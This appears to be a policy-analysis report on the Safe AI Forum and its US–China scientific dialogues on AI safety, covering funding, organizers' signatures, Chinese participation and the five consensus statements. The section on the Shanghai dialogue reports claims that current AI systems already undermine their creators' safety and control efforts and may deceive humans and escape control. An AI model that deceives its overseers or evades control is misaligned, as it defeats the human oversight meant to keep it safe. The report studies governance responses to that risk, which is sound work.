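Both dates can be right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, lists two grants for SAIF's work under 2024, one to FAR.AI and one to SAIF's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. SAIF therefore seems to have existed as a legal body in 2024 while FAR.AI still ran part of its affairs. FAR.AI's report on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, still called SAIF a fiscally sponsored project. SCAI's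 *Fynn Heide* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference, did the same as late as April 26, 2025. The first three dialogues took place under FAR.AI's sponsorship, and the Shanghai dialogue was the first that SAIF held as a fully independent organization.

The two organizations remain close. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity, and FAR.AI expected the teams to stay in touch because their missions overlap. Gleave also did his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell.

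Heide's background is in research on China. FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*, lists earlier jobs at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, at two consultancies on Chinese policy, and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. The Chinese government sanctioned the Mercator Institute in March 2021, in a dispute with the European Union over Xinjiang. Any objection Beijing had to Heide's connection with the institute didn't prevent two dialogues in China, both of which included meetings with senior Chinese officials.

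### Research, public advocacy and lobbying

A skeptical guest has less reason to doubt the impartiality of a convener that does research than of one that campaigns, and more reason to doubt one that lobbies than either. US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempting to influence legislation, and lets a charity like SAIF do a limited amount of it. Asking governments in general terms to adopt stricter rules is advocacy. None of the four organizations most closely involved in the dialogues mentions lobbying when describing its work, but all of them, or their leaders, try to influence policy.

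SAIF studies how countries could cooperate on AI safety. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, written for prospective research fellows, lists current topics that include procedures for reporting AI incidents across borders and ways to verify that a country is keeping its commitments. SAIF also advises other nonprofits, but only those "aligned with our mission". Its advocacy consists mainly of the consensus statements, which it helps the participants take to people in power. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads the day after agreeing on them. In Venice, they presented a statement to a group of policymakers. SAIF therefore hosts the discussions and also wants their conclusions adopted.

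FAR.AI is primarily a technical research organization. According to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it also tests models before release, consults for the companies that build the most advanced ones, advises governments and publishes safety rankings of models. *Individual Signatories* lists Gleave as a signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI in Beijing, signed it too, so it is hard to call the appeal a Western position.

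**CHAI** is an academic research group whose stated goal is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", which implies a criticism of the field as it is. Most of the advocacy comes from Russell personally. When Russell and other experts published a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* in May 2024, a press release from the University of Oxford (2024) quoted Russell's demand for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Russell called it "utterly reckless" to make AI systems more capable before anyone understands how to make them safe. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records that Russell spoke to policymakers in New Delhi in February 2026 on behalf of another body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The companies with most to lose from Russell's proposals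 were American, so a Chinese guest had little reason to see them as directed at China. But an engineer at any large AI company in either country could reasonably see Russell as an opponent.

**The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative**, a research center at the University of Oxford, has a looser connection to the series, through individuals. Its director, Robert Trager, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and SAIF researcher Saad Siddiqui is also an affiliate of the center, according to Foresight Institute's *Saad Siddiqui*. The university was not a partner in the first dialogue, which is called IDAIS-Oxford only because its venue, Ditchley Park, is near Oxford.

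The center's work is policy research that ends in recommendations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Trager and Bengio, examines the governments' own AI summits. Siddiqui and colleagues' work is more relevant to conveners because it proposes topics for US–China dialogues. They compared over 40 policy documents from the two countries' governments and companies, looked for common ground, and set aside anything too sensitive. Their recommendations included talks on technical standards for testing AI and on ways to identify AI-generated content. A convener who follows this method starts from what both countries already say they care about, whereas IDAIS starts from extreme risk and looks for people in both countries who care about it.

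### Who pays

Known grants to SAIF total about $2.7 million and come from three funders. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave $1.08 million in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended two grants, according to its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation in California, which mostly funds other causes, made the two grants listed in its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

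| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 (2024) | General support of SAIF, paid through FAR.AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 (2024) | General support of IDAIS, paid to SAIF's own entity |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 (two grants) | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 (2025) | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 (2026) | Core support for IDAIS |

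About 83 percent of this money came from two funders that regard advanced AI as a potential catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund committee responsible for Tallinn's $500,000 grant approaches organizations itself and doesn't take applications, according to the fund's *Initiative Committee* page, so formally the grant was not SAIF's idea. The committee's members are Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters. The fund lists no grant to SAIF in its 2025 and 2026 rounds, so Packard's money may matter more now than its share of the total suggests.

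The same two funders support most of the surrounding organizations. Tallinn gave FAR.AI $383,000 in 2024 and the Oxford center $311,000 in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start CHAI in 2016 and recommended $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and other field-building work, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Heide's guide for organizers of such dialogues, also received $183,000 from Tallinn in 2024. An official who heard from CHAI, the Oxford center and SAIF that Chinese scientists are worried about AI would be hearing it from three organizations with overlapping donors.

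There is no public record of a Chinese grant to SAIF. The two Shanghai institutes may have paid some of the costs of the 2025 meeting, as hosts often do, but SAIF's account of the event names them only as partners. Tallinn's money comes from a third country, Estonia, but Estonia belongs to NATO and hardly anyone in Beijing would consider it neutral. Chinese funding would weaken the complaint that the West pays for the dialogues, but it would also let critics in Washington make the kind of argument they once made about Cyrus Eaton and Pugwash.

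In their guide, Guest and colleagues want funders without party ties or a hawkish or dovish reputation. Packard meets this standard most easily. Open Philanthropy is a harder case because its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million in 2019 to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers later recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment.

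Tallinn's record is mixed too. The Initiative Committee's list also includes a $300,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls. The description includes no requirement that the research favor tighter controls, and the bureau was also working at the time on rules that would have made American AI developers report on their models. But the grant is listed three lines below the one for IDAIS, so a Chinese official who looked up who pays for IDAIS would quickly see it.

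SAIF is indirectly associated, through its donors, with punitive measures against one of the parties, so it fails the strictest version of the UN's test for mediators, which rules out any such association. SAIF could reduce the association only by finding different donors. But none of this shows that a funder shaped a dialogue to suit American policy. SAIF didn't receive the donors' other grants, and large donors support many organizations that disagree with each other.

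SAIF also says that it takes no money from corporate AI labs. This only partly protects it from the suspicion that it works for a particular American company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that Tallinn and Packard also contributed to a research fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might gain if its competitors in Hangzhou or Beijing slowed down, but would lose if governments adopted the strict rules that the IDAIS statements call for.

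### Heide's advice and SAIF's practice

Heide's guide appeared on October 31, 2023, the day CHAI released the first consensus statement and less than two weeks after the meeting ended. Heide, then at GovAI, wrote it with two colleagues, and all three acknowledged that they had limited experience of such dialogues. Although the guide doesn't set SAIF's rules, it is the most detailed record of what one of SAIF's founders thought a fair dialogue required, so it is reasonable to compare SAIF's dialogues with it.

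On fairness between countries, the dialogues follow the guide well. They had Chinese and Western conveners from the start, they publish their statements in English and Chinese, and they have met in both China and Europe. As the guide recommends, participants also come from third countries, among them Singapore, Canada and Ireland. The signatures on the first three statements, as CHAI and the IDAIS site list them, show how the balance changed:

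| Dialogue | Signatories | Based in China | Organizing staff (SAIF, FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | 5 |

The Ditchley statement was mainly a Western document with four eminent Chinese signatories, but the next two statements were not. The guide also recommends inviting people with varied opinions of the other country, so that a delegation doesn't consist entirely of hawks or of doves. The lists look weakest on this point, because the Americans on them are mostly computer scientists and people from institutions that favor international dialogue, such as the Carnegie Endowment. Including a well-known American China hawk would have made the statements more persuasive in Washington.

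The guide recommends that facilitators be open about their motives. SAIF states its mission plainly, so invitees can tell that it worries about extreme risk. It is less open about funding. The general description of IDAIS on the series' site rules out funding from corporate labs but does not name the funders. Participants can find them in the funders' own databases, but only if they know where to look.

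The guide's advice about what to discuss is harder to reconcile with impartiality. Guest and colleagues hope for "collaborative truth-seeking", in which participants work out together what is true about AI risk, but they also want facilitators to keep the discussion on safety. They worry that people who come away excited by powerful AI, or anxious to build it before the other country does, may push for reckless development. If a group of scientists examined the evidence honestly and concluded that the dangers were small and the benefits of moving faster were large, the dialogue would have failed by the guide's standards, even though the truth-seeking had succeeded.

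Guest and colleagues have a reasonable defense. They accept some mention of benefits and object only to a disproportionate interest in capabilities. They also argue that a meeting on every effect of AI would treat each one superficially. But a dialogue designed this way can't settle whether the danger deserves so much attention. SAIF's practice is close to the guide's advice. The topics it lists for the Venice sessions included early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and the Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive people.

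A related piece of advice could also make a Chinese participant suspect bias towards one country. The guide warns that a dialogue might spread technical knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and suggests rules against sharing such details. One reason applies equally to both countries, since companies and universities may keep their staff at home if they fear leaks. Another is that coordination becomes harder when more actors have the know-how. Guest and colleagues admit that people can have legitimate reasons to want broader access to advanced AI. Even so, the rule is a greater disadvantage to whichever country is behind, and in 2023 that was China. Someone in Beijing who already sees export controls as containment may see "don't share capabilities" the same way, even when it comes from people who would like American companies to slow down too.

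The guide also says that participants should feel they are "co-creating" the results. It then suggests policies for organizers to put up for discussion, including licenses for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters. The Ditchley statement called for similar measures, with registration of the most capable models, independent audits and government monitoring of big data centers. The organizers may have steered the group towards conclusions they had prepared in advance. It is at least as likely that both lists drew on the same ideas, since Guest and colleagues took their proposals from papers by leading figures in the field, and Bengio and Russell are unlikely to have needed Heide's guidance on regulation. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing the first draft and knowing who changed it.

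### Organizers who sign the statements

Gleave and Heide signed all three statements in the table. McGurk signed in Beijing and Venice, where Siddiqui and another SAIF researcher, Isabella Duan, also signed. The IDAIS site lists McGurk as a signatory of the Ditchley statement too, but CHAI's original list doesn't. The Ditchley list identified Heide as a GovAI scholar and didn't mention Heide's role as an organizer. A careful reader could discover that role from the bottom of the same release, which gave Heide as the press contact, with a FAR.AI address.

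One can object that the people who choose the guests, arrange the agenda and look after the text should not also sign it. SAIF exists to reduce extreme AI risk, so its director's signature on a warning about that risk adds no information and may even take some away. A guest who doubts a sentence has to raise the doubt with a host who intends to sign it, and a government official who sees organizers among the names may wonder how much of the document the scientists wrote. The objection is stronger because the number of such signatures has grown from two to five, and because some of the staff who sign are policy researchers or managers, although the text is presented as the scientists' own.

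There is also a case for letting organizers sign the dialogues' statements. Organizers who believe in the danger under discussion would mislead people by posing as disinterested. Jones advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral, which means saying what they think, and the guide repeats this advice. Organizers make their views clearer by signing a statement than by publishing a mission statement. There is a precedent in Joseph Rotblat, who signed the manifesto that led to the Pugwash conferences and then ran them for decades. Some of the organizers are also experts. Gleave, for example, is an AI researcher who could plausibly be invited to someone else's dialogue. Official conveners such as Russell and Yao sign too, and it would be odd to invite Russell to discuss AI risk but forbid him to endorse the result.

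Openness is a convincing reason for SAIF to disclose its views, but it had already done so. Its employees' signatures also add little to the statements. Without the five staff members, the Venice text would still have had 28 names, including Bengio, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatures also have little bearing on fairness between countries, because a statement that applies the same demands to American and Chinese developers doesn't become pro-American when a SAIF employee signs it. They do add to the suspicion that the host wanted a particular conclusion. SAIF could easily reduce that suspicion by listing its staff separately as organizers who support the text. Their commitment would still be public, and readers could count how many guests signed.

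## The five dialogues from 2023 to 2026 and how Chinese participants responded

The guests at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have become much less Western since the series began. Excluding the organizers' staff, four of the 17 people who signed the Ditchley Park statement in October 2023 worked at Chinese institutions. In Shanghai in July 2025, 15 of 28 did. The subject of the dialogues has also changed, as the table shows. The table's counts include the organizers' staff.

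| Dialogue | Hosts | Main concern | Signatories at Chinese institutions | Signatories elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | 4 | 15 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that AI must not cross | 13 | 12 |
| Venice, September 2024 | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines and preparing for emergencies | 12 | 21 |
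| Shanghai, July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | 15 | 17 |
| London, April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks by people using AI | at least 2 | at least 2 |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. IDAIS lists 32 signatories for Shanghai, but Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* reported soon after the meeting that Hinton and 20 other experts had signed. More people may have signed later. For London, Tsinghua IIIS, the university institute that Andrew Yao heads, published *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It names the four founders of the series as signatories and mentions numerous others without giving a total.

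### From red lines to emergency plans

The first statement touched on most of the later topics. The signatories at Ditchley Park warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might "escape human control altogether", according to the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI released. They asked governments to define red lines, limits that no AI system may cross, and to ensure they could quickly shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

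They left the choice of red lines to the Beijing meeting. There the signatories proposed prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The list covers both loss of control and misuse. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the signatories as warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

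The signatories took Cold War cooperation as their model, recalling that scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear catastrophe. After the Venice meeting, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, made a similar comparison with the Pugwash Conferences. Chinese scientists had little part in that history, having stayed away from Pugwash for about twenty years.

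In Venice, the participants worked on how to enforce the red lines. Under their plan, each country would have an authority that registers advanced models and collects reports of accidents. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The national authorities would meet in an international body to agree on emergency plans, and countries might eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance. The full text appears in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a page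 from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Ya-Qin Zhang founded.

The Venice signatories also wanted research on how countries could check each other's claims, including through mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for instance, record whether it had taken part in a large training run. Such hardware could also help enforce export controls on semiconductors, and FAR.AI and three American policy organizations discussed both at a conference in Washington in mid-2025. One of the proposals was Congressman Bill Foster's bill to require chips to verify their location, which was meant to prevent smuggling. FAR.AI's announcement of the conference appears on the same page as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

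A Chinese scientist could support using such chips to let two rivals check on each other but still object to one rival using them to enforce an embargo. SAIF had separated from FAR.AI by the time of the Washington conference, but FAR.AI's chief executive sat on SAIF's board. Two Chinese institutions co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue less than two months later, so either they didn't know about the conference or they didn't consider it a reason to stay away.

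### Deception by AI systems

In Shanghai, the participants stopped treating loss of control as mainly a problem for the future. They wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as IDAIS reports, and gave examples. They asked governments to make developers test and monitor advanced models, called for red lines that countries could verify, and recommended research on systems that are safe by design. In its *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about that summer's events in Shanghai, Concordia AI interpreted the change of tense as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia was not independent of the statement, which its chief executive, Brian Tse, had signed.

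Skeptics can repeat the experiments behind this agenda, even though it may seem the most partisan of the five because it centered on the more disputed of the two dangers. The signatories' inference from those experiments is harder to test. They wrote that the evidence suggests future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", but a skeptic could accept every experiment and still think the models were responding to artificial test conditions.

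Some of the concern in China came from outside the dialogue. Days later, at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the country's main AI event, the engineer Zheng Nanning warned that an AI system in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April and had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before, according to Concordia AI. Zheng did not sign any of the first four statements. So at least one Chinese expert with access to the leadership raised loss of control at an event where SAIF did not choose the speaker or write the agenda.

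### Why London turned to attacks by people

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now a formal co-host. The participants predicted that within a year, people with few resources and no government backing would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly. The text of these predictions is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

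Most of the demands were practical:

- Governments should strengthen the defenses of hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and learn to test models for dangerous abilities themselves.
- A legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, should require testing before release and delay the release of models that exceed set limits.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.
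- Companies that make DNA and similar material to order should have to screen what their customers are buying.

Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only in the last paragraph, as one of the broader risks that cyberattacks should warn people about.

Advances in AI are the simplest explanation for the change. The signatories at Ditchley Park had not mentioned cyberattacks, but these participants wrote that AI could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They also wrote that in two years AI had gone from scoring well below PhD-level biologists to outperforming them in designing and troubleshooting laboratory work.

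It is less clear that the participants' priorities had changed. Misuse had been on the agenda since 2023. Many of the London measures, such as testing before release, would also help against loss of control, so someone worried mainly about that danger could sign the London statement without giving up much. The participants also connected the two dangers, arguing that societies should learn from the cyber threat to prepare before new abilities emerge.

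Political convenience may also help explain why the signatories limited their warning to "non-state actors", although states have large cyber forces of their own. The limit meant that no American or Chinese signatory had to accuse either government of anything. Within weeks, Washington and Beijing agreed to the official talks that, by Bessent's account, were aimed at the same actors. SAIF and its guests may have anticipated what the governments would accept, or they and the governments may have been reacting to the same models.

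But the political explanation doesn't fit everything. Chinese sensitivities had not kept loss of control off the agenda in Shanghai, where it was the main topic even though two Chinese institutions were co-hosts and senior officials met the scientists afterwards. The London signatories also wrote that delaying release is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled. At the conference in Shanghai, former Google chief Eric Schmidt had said that China's leading models tend to be open-weight while most American ones are not, Pandaily reported. A text written to suit Beijing would probably not have singled out such models.

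Events are therefore the best-supported explanation for the choice of topic, since the participants gave them as their reason. Politics more likely influenced how the participants described the attackers than why they chose the topic, and even that is a guess based on timing and wording.

### Who signed and who came back

Yao and Zhang are founders of the series as well as participants, and both have signed all five statements. Yao was the first Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has taught the founders of many leading Chinese technology companies, according to a New York Times article republished in Portside's *Sunday Science*. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Their role as founders makes it hard to call IDAIS a purely Western project, although a Western nonprofit organizes it.

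Zhang and Yao's public remarks are favorable but don't address whether the hosts are fair. At Ditchley Park, Zhang called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao stressed working together as a global community. After Venice, Zhang praised the "pivotal role" of IDAIS in explaining extreme risks. All these remarks come from the organizers' press releases, and a founder who praises the series is also praising their own work.

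In a more independent remark, Yao told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, was arriving faster than expected (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He said safety was critical because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. One would expect a theoretical computer scientist to give that reason, and Yao did not need SAIF to supply it. However, the remark is only evidence of his views on AI and doesn't show what he thinks of SAIF.

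Other signatories are better placed to know what the Chinese government would tolerate. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Xue Lan, who heads the university's institute for the international governance of AI, each signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Fu spent a career representing China abroad and would quickly notice a text that served American policy. Fu's three signatures are good evidence that the statements don't look anti-Chinese to an experienced Chinese diplomat. The signatures are weaker evidence about how the hosts ran the meetings, because Fu, Xue and the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher Zeng Yi joined the Venice meeting only remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR.

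In Shanghai, two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also signed. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, helps write technical standards and advises on policy. Wei Kai directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying leads a group on AI governance in an industry alliance linked to it. Their signatures don't commit the ministry, but the two probably had at least informal permission, because employees of a government institute take a risk if they sign a foreign organization's text without knowing that their superiors will accept it.

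People from Chinese AI companies signed too. The chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing, and a founder of the start-up Stepfun signed in Shanghai. If governments adopted the statements, their companies would have to register models, pay for audits and perhaps delay products. This makes their signatures more informative than those of academics, who might receive some of the new research money. However, the statements are not binding, so signing placed no immediate burden on them.

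Of the 17 people at Chinese institutions who signed at least one of the first three statements, 11 had signed another by July 2025, including all those who had signed at Ditchley Park. The six who signed only once include Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), and the head of research at ByteDance. They also include Zhipu's chief executive and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, who signed different statements, Tang's being the one from Venice.

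A return rate of 11 out of 17 is strong evidence that Chinese guests did not find the meetings unfair to their country. It is weaker evidence about whether the hosts favored a conclusion, since guests who agreed with that conclusion would have little reason to object.

### Chinese hosts and Chinese accounts

BAAI co-hosted the meeting in Beijing, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the one in Shanghai. The three meetings in Europe had no Chinese co-hosts. All three Chinese institutions already had a connection to the series. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, had signed at Ditchley Park, Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had signed in Venice.

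So the co-hosts were not three outside institutions that each examined SAIF and approved of it. Yao, a founder of the series, in effect arranged for an institute he directed to support it. But the order of events would probably be the same if people had attended, found the meetings fair and recommended them to their employers. Either way, a foreign group could hardly bring Hinton, Russell and senior officials together in Shanghai if the authorities objected.

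Tsinghua's websites present IDAIS as an international project that Chinese scientists helped to found. AIR's account of the first dialogue credits the four scientists with convening it and puts Zhang in the headline. Tsinghua IIIS is open about the Western organizer, and reports that Fynn Heide of SAIF led a delegation to Yao's college in March 2026 for a joint seminar on AI safety. Neither institute treats SAIF's nationality or its opinion of AI risk as needing explanation. But some of this coverage is less independent than it looks. AIR's text about Venice, according to a note attached to it, first appeared on SAIF's own WeChat account.

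Language is a small source of inequality in the dialogues. Tsinghua AIR published the Ditchley, Venice and London statements in both languages and labeled the English text as the original each time. Yao and Zhang had no trouble arguing over English wording, since English is the usual language of AI research and both worked in the United States for many years. A Chinese official or engineer with weaker English would be at a disadvantage. The London statement also contains a translation error. In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but in the official Chinese version it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The error favors neither side, but it suggests that the Chinese text was checked less.

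Chinese press coverage of the Shanghai meeting was friendly. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, reported on it for Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times group, whose newspaper is known for nationalism and often attacks Western organizations. Gu named SAIF as one of the three hosts without remarking that it is Western. The article describes the earlier Beijing statement as a call to put a "tightening spell" on AI, a reference to the magic headband that controls the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. Huanqiu would have been quick to attack SAIF if the authorities had wanted it to, so the article is decent evidence that they didn't want an attack in July 2025, more than a year before Beijing reacted with hostility to a Western call to slow AI development.

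### People who did not come or did not sign

SAIF invites scientists partly because they are worried about AI, so one would expect them to be worried at the end of a meeting. Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, five months before the first dialogue. That one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a professor of international relations now at Fudan University, co-wrote the May 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks, according to the University of Oxford. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were also co-authors. Gao signed the Shanghai statement the following year, as an observer could have predicted from the paper.

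Such signatures can't show how common the concern is among Chinese scientists, because SAIF could find fifteen worried researchers for a meeting even if only one in ten shared the worry. An American official who wants to know what the field in China believes would learn more from a survey of researchers SAIF had never contacted.

The same evidence also counts against the more hostile interpretation that Western organizers talked their Chinese guests into fearing AI. If they had, we would not expect the guests to have expressed that fear in other settings before the meetings. Zhang's signature from May 2023 is therefore good evidence that Zhang's concern is genuine, but weak evidence that SAIF is persuasive.

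Little is recorded about disagreement inside the meetings. The organizers' release about Ditchley Park says that "attendees" produced the joint statement, but Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that more than 20 experts came and some of them signed. The list of signatories has 19 names, including two organizers, so at least a few guests did not sign. They may have disagreed with the statement, or their employers may have forbidden them to sign.

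Zhou Bowen's absence from the list of signatories in Shanghai is more puzzling. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, and IDAIS names Zhou among the prominent participants. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed. The head of a government-backed laboratory may prefer not to sign any political recommendations, and a laboratory whose director objected strongly would probably not have co-hosted. Still, readers can learn little from a list of signatories about the people who did not sign.

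Refusals to attend are even harder to find. A Chinese scientist who considers SAIF a front for American interests, or thinks talk of losing control is science fiction, can decline the invitation by email and nobody else will hear of it. SAIF could publish how many people it invited from each country and how many accepted, without naming anyone. If four in five Chinese invitees accepted, that would be much better evidence of trust than another statement with famous signatories.

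### What Chinese scientists gain at home

Chinese participants may have their own reasons for taking part. A scientist in Beijing who wants more money for safety research, or stricter rules for companies, has a stronger case when a Nobel laureate attends. On this view, Chinese participants are using SAIF at least as much as it is using them. They don't need SAIF to be neutral, or even especially fair, as long as it brings people Chinese officials want to meet.

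Hinton's visit to Shanghai, apparently his first trip to China, fits this well. During the dialogue, Hinton, Yao, Schmidt and a former Microsoft executive met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents the visitors as experts attending the city's conference, so Shanghai got some of the credit for Hinton's presence. During the conference, Hinton also told a vice minister of science and technology that AI must remain under human control. A Chinese scientist who has said the same for years might be glad to have Hinton repeat it.

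The series can also help Chinese scientists promote their own ideas. In July 2024, Zhou proposed the "45-degree law", which holds that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its abilities, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Xinhua Silk Road, a service of the state news agency, describes Zhou's mission as "presenting China's solutions to the world" and then mentions Zhou's part in the Venice dialogue. A year later, an official of China's main economic planning agency praised the law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. The official might have praised it without the Venice dialogue, but Zhou's appearance there among foreign laureates may have helped.

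Zhang has claimed a larger effect, saying in FAR.AI's release about Venice that the IDAIS statements had become "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy. Zhang is in a position to know something about this, but named no law or official and had an interest in the series' success. The organizers also reported that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but they didn't name the officials, who made no commitments and had good reason to be polite to famous visitors.

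The best available sign of the dialogues' influence is a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025. It sets red lines and early warnings for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. Most of these were on the Beijing list, and early-warning thresholds were part of the Venice plan. The laboratory also went beyond a declaration by testing 18 leading models for these dangers. But Concordia's chief executive takes part in IDAIS, the framework is not a government rule, and the laboratory could have drawn much the same list from similar frameworks that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already published.

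CAICT did not go as far. Days after the two CAICT employees signed the call for red lines in Shanghai, China's AI safety association released updated voluntary commitments, which CAICT had helped develop and 22 Chinese companies had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess possible abuse more thoroughly. Concordia AI found that the new version does not say what the frontier risks are. The new version also dropped the earlier one's references to AI agents and robots.

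## Two dialogues with other conveners: Brookings–Tsinghua and Singapore

The Safe AI Forum is both Western and concerned about AI catastrophe, so IDAIS alone can't show which matters more to a Chinese guest. Two other dialogues help separate these factors. The Brookings Institution is American, but it is a general policy institute that wasn't founded to warn about AI. Singapore's government is outside the US–China rivalry, but it entrusted much of its 2025 scientific exchange on AI safety to people who warn about AI, including three founders of IDAIS.

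### How Brookings and Tsinghua run their dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) first met to discuss AI and national security in Beijing in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Fu Ying and John Allen led the early rounds. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, later signed three IDAIS statements. Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired Marine general who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan.

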